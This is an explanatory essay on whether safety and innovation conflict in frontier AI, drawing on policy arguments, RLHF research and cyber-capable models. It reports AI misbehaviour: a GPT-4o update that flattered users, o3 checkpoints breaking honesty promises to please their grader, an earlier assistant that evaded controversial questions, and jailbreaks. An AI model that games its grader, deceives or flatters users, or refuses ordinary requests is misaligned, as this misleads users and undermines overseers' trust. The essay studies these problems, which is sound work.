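# Can frontier AI risks be managed without guardrails? The claim that innovation and safety do not conflict

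## What is claimed when safety and innovation are said not to conflict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The models write software, work on scientific problems and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. People disagree about how dangerous they are and who should control the risks. AI companies, investors and politicians often say that innovation and safety do not conflict, and some conclude that the companies can manage the risks without outside rules.

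The debate is mostly about two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and adds automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. He thinks the cyber risk is already here, based on evidence from his company's model Claude Mythos Preview.

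Others accept a shorter list of risks. *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, grants that AI can help people commit fraud and carry out cyberattacks, and that AI agents sometimes find ways around their restrictions. It rejects numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction because extinction would take a long chain of events, from a model acquiring hostile goals to people failing to notice, and nobody has data on how likely the whole chain is. Even the shorter list raises the question of who should reduce the risks, since the victims of a cyberattack rarely include the company that built the model.

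A guardrail is any limit meant to prevent such harm, and the word covers three quite different things:

- a technical safeguard in a product, such as a filter that blocks answers to requests for malware;
- a company's own rule, such as a policy of holding back a model that fails certain tests, which the company can rewrite when it likes;
- an external constraint, meaning a limit that someone outside the company can enforce: a law, a regulator, a court, an insurer, or an auditor with powers.

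Hardly anyone objects to safeguards in products or to companies' own rules. The quarrel is over external constraints.

### Three claims that often travel together

The compatibility claim is that making AI safer need not slow innovation. The stronger and more specific complementarity claim is that safety research advances capabilities and capability research advances safety. Safety research here means research meant to make AI systems behave as intended or resist misuse, or to reveal their dangers. The sufficiency claim is that companies' own safety work makes external constraints unnecessary.

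The Center for Data Innovation makes the first of these arguments in the title of its publication and supports it by claiming that capability and safety complement each other. It argues that more capable AI gives researchers better tools for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, working out what happens inside it, and testing safeguards, so a freeze on capability would also freeze some of the means of control. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, by the economists Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), describes a related mechanism. Companies that compete to sell the best coding assistant have to make it do what the programmer asks, so competition may produce controllable AI even if nobody at those companies is thinking about safety.

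Even if all of that is true, the sufficiency claim does not follow, because customers pay for the safety that protects them. A programmer will pay more for an assistant that follows her instructions, but little or nothing extra for one that also refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital, since she is not the one at risk. The company can therefore do too little to protect the hospital, even if that protection is cheap and research on following instructions makes it cheaper.

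Voluntary restraint could also be sufficient where safety and innovation conflict. In CyberScoop's *The AI security race needs accountability, not overregulation*, Art Gilliland, who runs the security company Delinea, presents Anthropic's decision to delay the wider release of Mythos as a model of responsible innovation. If he is right, the case is evidence that a company will restrain itself. But the restraint is impressive because Anthropic had to give up speed for safety, making customers wait for a product that already existed.

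### Who calls the choice false

*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in December 2025 by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), opens by complaining that Washington debates "pit innovation against safety", which it counts among several "false choices". The guardrails a16z accepts are mostly laws about how AI is used. It proposes that fraud committed with AI should still be treated as fraud, that discrimination by AI should fall under civil rights law, and that children should get extra protection. A federal office would test models for dangerous capabilities, but a16z does not propose giving it the power to stop a release. Developers would disclose who built a model, when, for what uses, in which languages and on what terms, but the list does not include safety test results.

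An earlier a16z piece, *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that lawmakers regulated websites and browsers but left the internet's underlying protocols alone, and that burdens on model development would favour large companies over start-ups. The firm invests in those start-ups, so it has a stake in the answer. It still asks for a good deal of external constraint, mostly at the point of use or after harm has occurred.

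Lord Holmes of Richmond, who introduced an AI regulation bill in the House of Lords, uses a similar phrase for nearly the opposite purpose. At a London conference covered by Hogg (2025) in *'Complete nonsense' to choose between AI innovation and regulation*, he attacked the "false dichotomy" between regulation and innovation and said "right-size regulation" is good for innovators and investors. Carvão (2024), in *The Dual Imperative*, goes further, arguing that containing catastrophic risks will take technical inventions that do not yet exist and that regulation has to create the incentive to look for them.

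a16z and Holmes use similar language, "false choices" and a "false dichotomy", but they disagree about whether the law should apply to model development at all. a16z denies that innovation conflicts with *safety*, while Holmes denies that it conflicts with *regulation*.

Two other prominent speakers think the tension between safety and innovation is real. US Vice President Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also said this did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", a line Hodges (2025) quotes approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, Vance said, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public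 or the company.

Amodei, who runs such a company, starts from a premise close to Vance's, that every new technology "presents a dilemma between innovation and safety". He says regulation that prevents harm can also reduce a product's benefits and discourage new products. He still argues for binding regulation of frontier models, because he judges the danger large enough to justify these losses. Whether a person believes in a trade-off therefore predicts very little about their politics.

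By September 2026, some industry insiders doubted that safety and innovation were compatible. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported their view that the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Their testimony is not measured evidence, but it carries some weight because they profit from speed.

Unqualified statements of the sufficiency claim are surprisingly hard to find. A 2026 essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, comes close. It calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures and says that nobody in government can or should work out the rules. But it also envisions an industry-designed body with enforcement powers granted by Congress, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body would be an external constraint even if the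 industry wrote its rules, because it could punish companies. The essay also draws on the law professor Aram Gavoor, who observes that companies regulate themselves partly to keep the government away. If so, self-regulation depends partly on the threat of law. Gilliland wants no direct government regulation but does want "meaningful consequences" for companies that cause demonstrated harm.

*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, denies in its title that self-regulation is enough. The economic reason to expect self-regulation to fall short is much older than AI.

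### Why a company may skip a test worth running

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, 2024) applies this idea to AI, arguing that without enforceable standards that cover everyone, some companies will cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the harm.

Some invented numbers show how this works. A company is about to release a model that has a 3% chance of causing an accident, and the accident would do $10 billion of damage. A testing programme costs $100 million and would cut the chance to 1%. The expected damage avoided is

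$$(0.03 - 0.01) \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$200\text{ million},$$

so society as a whole, the company included, comes out $100 million ahead by testing. The company, however, would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Its own expected saving is $20 million, for which it would have to pay $100 million. It skips the test. Nobody in the company needs to be reckless or badly informed for this to happen.

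Now suppose that testing also reassures business customers and brings in $90 million of extra profit from sales. The company gains $110 million by spending $100 million, so self-interest is enough to make it test. But if the extra profit were only $70 million, the company would skip the test again, although the danger to everyone else would be the same.

Finally, suppose a legislature requires the test but designs the rule badly, and duplicate audits and paperwork raise the cost to society to $300 million. The test still avoids only $200 million of damage. Even if the extra $90 million in sales were all new value rather than business taken from rivals, the benefits would total $290 million, which is less than the cost.

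| Case | Company's expected gain | Society's expected gain | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test costs $100m | 20 − 100 = −$80m | 200 − 100 = +$100m | No |
| Test also wins $90m in sales | 20 + 90 − 100 = +$10m | At least +$100m | Yes, unprompted |
| Badly designed rule, test costs $300m | 20 − 300 = −$280m | 200 − 300 = −$100m | Yes, under compulsion |

Liability is an alternative to regulation in advance. If courts made the company pay for all the damage, its expected saving from testing would rise to $200 million and it would choose to test, without any official having to know how testing works. Bryan and Teodoridis report that economic theory tends to favour this kind of liability over prior bans when nobody can yet say which line of development is dangerous. But a company with $3 billion cannot pay $10 billion in damages, so its expected saving would be at most $60 million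 and it would still skip the test. The larger the accident, the less effective liability becomes. Liability is also an external constraint, so its success would not show that the sufficiency claim is right.

Innovation also has positive externalities. Bryan and Teodoridis stress that an inventor captures only part of the value of a breakthrough. A company that must pay for every harm but collects only some of the benefit will therefore innovate too little. A delay that keeps a useful medical tool off the market harms patients, and that harm should be counted as a loss to society.

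Competition can make testing more expensive for a company than for society. If testing delays a release, a rival may take the company's customers, but society does not become poorer by the same amount. A rule that binds both companies removes this added expense. Bryan and Teodoridis also cite work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole suggesting that competition can discourage companies from acting well, by taking sales from those that do, or encourage them to, by shrinking the profits they give up.

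### What regulators do not know

The $300 million case is the serious objection to external constraints, and Amodei mentions two of the reasons to think such cases are common. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed for economic decisions is scattered among the people who make them, so a central authority cannot gather it. Under the Collingridge dilemma, a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and the technology is hard to change by the time they are clear. In the example, a $100 million test is worth its cost to society only if it lowers the chance of an accident by at least one percentage point. A regulator has to judge whether the actual reduction is two points or half a point, for a kind of model that may not have existed the year before.

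Bryan and Teodoridis give evidence that lawmakers are bad at predicting how technology will develop. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, is over 100 pages long and never uses the words "large language model" or "generative". The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 does have rules for general-purpose models. Their example from nuclear power is more troubling. Engineers in the 1950s were exploring dozens of reactor designs. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the industry settled on light water reactors, which even then were not considered the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. The rule was meant to make reactors safer, but it may have kept the industry from adopting a safer design.

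Koonin (2026) objects on different grounds in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper. He doubts that governments can control the development of more capable systems, because the knowledge is public, anyone can rent the computing power, and a model is a file that people can copy in seconds. He also doubts that safety tests before release would work, because there are so many risks and a single model has so many uses. He thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, and already do, and he accepts that domestic oversight can make the companies it reaches more transparent and accountable.

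These arguments show that a rule can be worse than no rule, but not that a company would run the test if left alone. The company knows far more than a regulator about its model and what testing costs, but that knowledge does not change who pays for the accident, and a law can require the company to share it. Amodei writes that the risks were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for detailed rules, so Anthropic chose to back laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. He thinks the risks are now definite enough to regulate directly. Whether he is right about the timing depends on facts about the models. Vance's worry about incumbents also needs an answer, since a fixed cost of $100 million that a giant could easily absorb would put a start-up out of business. Exempting less powerful models, as Amodei and a16z both propose in their very different schemes, addresses much of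 that worry.

### What would count as evidence

Whether safety and innovation are compatible depends on how much a safeguard or rule reduces performance, raises spending or causes delay. When the safeguard is in the model itself, this burden is called the "alignment tax". Safeguards that leave a model as useful as before support the compatibility claim, as do laws after which investment and releases continue unchanged. Degraded models, long delays and cancelled products count against it. The claim says only that safety *need not* slow innovation, so a single safeguard with little burden is enough to make it true in the weak sense. It becomes interesting when it covers the measures that would prevent the worst harms.

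A safety technique that made models more useful, or a capability gain that helped researchers find or prevent dangerous behaviour, would be evidence that safety and innovation complement each other. Safety work that always held back innovation, or capabilities that grew faster than the methods for checking them, would be evidence against this. The size of each effect also matters, because safety research that advances capabilities more than it improves control still raises risk, even though safety and innovation are helping each other.

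The sufficiency claim needs the strongest evidence. It gains support when companies pay for precautions that bring them no sales, even after rivals stop and where no law is expected. Evidence against it includes companies dropping promises that become expensive, and harm that a known and affordable precaution would have prevented. An absence of disasters is weak evidence. In the example, a release is 97% likely to be accident-free without the test and 99% likely with it. Where a legislature was already drafting a bill, a company's good conduct may be a response to the bill.

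## Learning from human feedback: safety research that made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Researchers developed it partly because they worried about safety, and companies later used it to make chatbots follow instructions. It is probably the best evidence for one half of the complementarity claim, that safety research advances capabilities.

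In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, which is easy for chess but hard for a task like scrambling an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A rule based on a robot's sensor readings describes the task only roughly, so the robot may earn the reward without making an edible egg. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei, connected this problem to wider concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values.

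### How a preference becomes a reward

Their solution was to learn the reward from people. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The program trains to maximise the reward this network predicts, and people then compare clips of its new behaviour.

The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers for clip A add up to $R_A$ and those for clip B to $R_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

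$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}.$$

With totals of 2 for A and 1 for B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a less expected choice changes the network more. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap in points between two players corresponds to a probability that one beats the other.

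This took surprisingly little human time. On a set of simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, without a written rule for what a good backflip is.

The paper also describes an early failure in which a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. This happened when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the program learned to do that part very well.

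### InstructGPT and its alignment tax

Language models had a similar problem. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. In one test, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The training had three steps:

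1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and a reward model learned to predict the winner of each pair.
3. On 31,000 prompts, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

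In the last step, training maximised the average of

$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)} \;+\; \gamma \log \pi(w).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. The middle term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\text{demo}}$, the model that had only imitated demonstrations. Without this penalty, the model could more easily exploit mistakes in the reward model, as the Pong player did. The last term rewards the model for still predicting passages $w$ from GPT-3's original training text.

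Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it. The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were much the same on prompts customers wrote for GPT-3.

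The training also took little computing power. The 175-billion-parameter version needed 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' language tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. This finding gives AI companies a strong commercial reason to do safety research.

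The training did impose an alignment tax. With $\gamma$ set to zero, the models did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. Mixing the original training text back in reduced the declines on every test and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on sentence completion, while raters liked the answers about as much as before. InstructGPT still trailed on translation and two reading tests. Customers may not have minded, since classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers worried about the tax because people may not adopt a technique that makes a model worse.

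The safety gains were mixed. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a given text (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer without that request. When a prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. On a test of common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter model from the headline result was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

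The toxicity result arose because researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data, so the model learned to do what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues thought the greatest limitation of their models was perhaps that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. InstructGPT therefore resembles the coding assistant that a programmer will pay more for because it obeys her, but that doesn't protect anyone else. Even "what people want" describes the training target loosely, because the contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and they were judging requests from OpenAI's customers under instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote.

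### Did the research speed up the field?

A technique that makes models more useful also makes them more profitable, and the profit pays for more powerful models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some people who worried about catastrophic risk concluded that RLHF had done more harm than good. Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper, defended the research in January 2023.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explained that he never meant RLHF to be the final answer. He wanted to reach more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, which all require training on expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical. Getting a simple method like RLHF to work would remove that objection and let people study how it fails.

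He thought the acceleration was small for several reasons. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, so companies could have managed without RLHF, and that they would have developed it anyway once it mattered commercially. Safety researchers are also a small part of the field, and they are not trying to speed it up. Holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models already were, and progress would have been more abrupt when people found out. His "wild" guess was that his own work between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

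One commenter found this very hard to believe. ChatGPT was by some estimates the fastest-growing consumer application in history, with 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion in extra investment to the field, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system, which seemed odd if the technique was bound to be developed anyway.

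Christiano replied that the important differences were that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant anyone could try, and that the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

In the InstructGPT experiments, raters preferred the full RLHF model about 73% of the time over a model trained only to imitate demonstrations. That is a clear advantage, so "nearly as well" seems to overstate how the imitation-only model performed. But the figure counts a slight preference for one answer the same as a judgment that the other is useless, so it cannot show whether the imitation-only model would have failed as a product.

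Christiano and the commenter disagreed less once they put numbers on their views. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2–5%, and estimated that not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He also worried that more companies would enter the race, which estimates of delay do not measure.

Another commenter argued that Christiano faced a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing for safety, and if they would not have, his work is to blame for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has effects even if it is inevitable, and that one has to compare the good effects with the bad. This seems right, but it makes his defence depend on what safety researchers did with the head start. By his own account, they achieved less with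 it than he had hoped, because the more ambitious methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they began to work in interesting ways. He regarded this as the best argument against the value of the early work.

Everyone in this exchange accepted that RLHF made models more useful. Some of them thought this was the problem.

### Models that label harm

The complementarity claim also requires capability research to advance safety. Anthropic tested one way this could happen by using a model to do the work of human labellers. Its researchers had previously used human feedback to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless, but the assistant was evasive. Contractors had rewarded it for dodging harmful requests, so it often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

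Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmfulness with 16 written principles, the "constitution". They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They then asked the model to criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, repeating this up to four times. Finally, they trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers.

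The researchers then used a version of RLHF. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these comparisons with 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that model for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human feedback. It was almost never evasive and usually explained why it objected. Some of this improvement may come from a change in the test, since the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, whereas the human labels used to train the older assistants probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the assistant also became preachy and told people who had asked about racism or terrorism that they were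 "valid, valued, and cared for".

Capability mattered because a model has to recognise harm before it can label it. The researchers wrote 438 pairs of answers and tested whether models could pick the more helpful, honest or harmless answer in each pair. Larger models did better, and their accuracy improved further when they reasoned in writing first. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

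Bai and colleagues compared rewriting a harmful answer after criticising it with rewriting it straight away. Criticism helped small models but made no noticeable difference to large ones, which could fix the answer without first explaining what was wrong with it. The large models' criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, so the experiments do not quite show that more capable models criticise themselves better, as people sometimes claim.

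*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives a clearer example of capability helping with correction. Models had to remove offensive words from a sentence after reading written feedback. Larger models did much better, with the smallest GPT-3 model (about 350 million parameters) succeeding 1.0% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 38.5%. Training on human preferences did not help on this task, since the largest InstructGPT model succeeded 35.6% of the time.

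Bai and colleagues noted that AI supervision can keep up with more powerful systems only if the supervising model improves along with them and keeps to the goals people gave it. They also warned that automating these decisions could make them harder for people to see.

### Pleasing the judge

Flattery is an obvious way to get a good rating from a person. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

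OpenAI blamed its training signals, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the company had given too much influence to the thumbs-up button that users press when they like an answer. A user who enjoys hearing that her business plan is brilliant presses the button today but learns whether the plan is any good much later. The model's hidden instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) described a hacker who claimed to have extracted them before and after the withdrawal and to have found changes that could explain some of the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists remedies that cover both training methods and these instructions.

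OpenAI did not want its model to flatter users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that its published guide to model behaviour has a section on avoiding sycophancy. The company had the right goal but trained the model on a measure that did not match it.

The episode gives some support to people who trust the market, because users complained and a company with 500 million weekly users backed down within days. But users' ratings had also helped produce the flattery. Bryan and Teodoridis's argument that competition produces controllable AI works best when customers can tell quickly whether they got what they needed. Programmers can tell at once if their code does not run, but someone whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed may give it a thumbs-up.

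More recently, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, looked for a deeper version of the same problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its makers want or whatever it thinks will score well. The two motives are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards the right thing.

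The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or realise that it was in a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

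The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided with the grader against users and developers more often, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others.

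The study examines capability training with automated graders, so it does not directly test RLHF. The late o3 version also had no safety training, so the 87% does not estimate how often a finished product would lie. But the study does show that training for capability can itself create a safety problem, which is the opposite of what the complementarity claim predicts. The usual remedy of further training may not work, because a model that behaves well because it has correctly guessed what the grader rewards will get a full score, leaving nothing to correct.

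### Is RLHF a typical case?

Learning from human feedback is only one technique, so it cannot show whether safety and capability usually advance together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined statistically which safety test scores improve simply because models become more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

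The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of capabilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then computed the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, so a model's score on this component describes much of how capable it is. They ranked the models by this capability score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

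Here is an invented example with four models:

| Model | Maths test | Medical test | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.81 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 50 | −0.20 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 40 | −0.08 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 2.09 | 70 | 55 |

With only two capability tests that rise together, the first principal component weights them equally. Model A is 1.39 standard deviations below average in maths and 1.18 below in medicine, and its score is the sum of these divided by $\sqrt{2}$, or −1.81. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, the rank correlation is

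$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

From lowest to highest capability, the models rank A, B, C, D. On truthfulness, B and C swap places, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. On resistance to attacks, the order is C, D, A, B. Each model is two places from its capability rank, so $\sum d^2 = 16$ and $\rho = -0.6$. A company that released model D could accurately call it its most truthful model yet, even if nobody there had worked on truthfulness.

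The real results varied a great deal. In this selection, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
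| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or causing harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. By that standard, about half of the safety tests mostly measured capability, including the two tests of human preference, which RLHF trains for. InstructGPT's success is therefore a poor guide to safety research in general, because it came from research on the kind of safety most similar to capability. Sycophancy was worse in more capable models, a result that Ren and colleagues published nine months before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update.

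The researchers warn against guessing a test's group from its name. Calibration, for instance, means that a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy, while another measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20.

With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.1, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related. The jailbreak results therefore show little more than that resistance to jailbreaks does not clearly improve with capability. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the study leaves out several areas of safety research, including understanding what happens inside models and detecting hidden behaviour, because they had no established tests.

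A correlation across finished models also cannot isolate the effect of any particular technique. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would raise both scores. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the correlation for MT-Bench was still 0.64 among base models, which have no chat training. But a comparison across models can miss large effects like the one in InstructGPT, where feedback training led people to prefer a small model to one over a hundred times its size. Ren and colleagues analysed chat models and base models separately, so their correlations would not capture a gain from training a base model into a chat model.

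Ren and colleagues sensibly conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability will not solve. Their further conclusion, that theoretical work on alignment is counterproductive, does not follow from the data. A high correlation may only mean that the test is bad. Alignment researchers worry about rare situations in which a capable model pursues the wrong goal, and a test of 80 ordinary questions, like MT-Bench, would not reveal them.

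The o3 experiment of 2026 avoids some of these problems because it follows a single model through a single training run and measures a tendency that the 2024 study had no test for. The model became more capable and also more inclined to produce what it predicted its judge would favor, which is consistent with the sycophancy result.

The strongest negative correlations were for dangerous knowledge, at −0.88 for biology and −0.86 for cybersecurity. This is almost true by definition, since a more knowledgeable model also knows more that could help an attacker. A company can still train the model to refuse such requests. But jailbreaks can get around those refusals, and resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability in this study. A company therefore has to pay for that resistance separately, mostly for the benefit of people who are not its customers.

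## Safeguards on models that can hack: what they cost and whom they protect

In 2026 some companies accepted trade-offs to add this kind of protection because their models had become good at breaking into software. Anthropic first restricted a model to selected defenders, then sold a similar one to the public with filters. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data before releasing the model for anyone to download.

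### Two months of holding back

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to break into a program or crash it), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model could also write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to break in. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which is what its customers pay for.

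Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By June these roughly 50 participants had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

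Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else for two months, until it launched a successor on 9 June. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The lost sales are hard to estimate, partly because Anthropic may not have had the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model. In June it rationed subscribers' use of the successor because capacity was short. Holding back also had commercial advantages. Organisations spent the two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and a recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The case is good evidence that a company will hold back a dangerous product, but weaker evidence that it will do so at a heavy loss.

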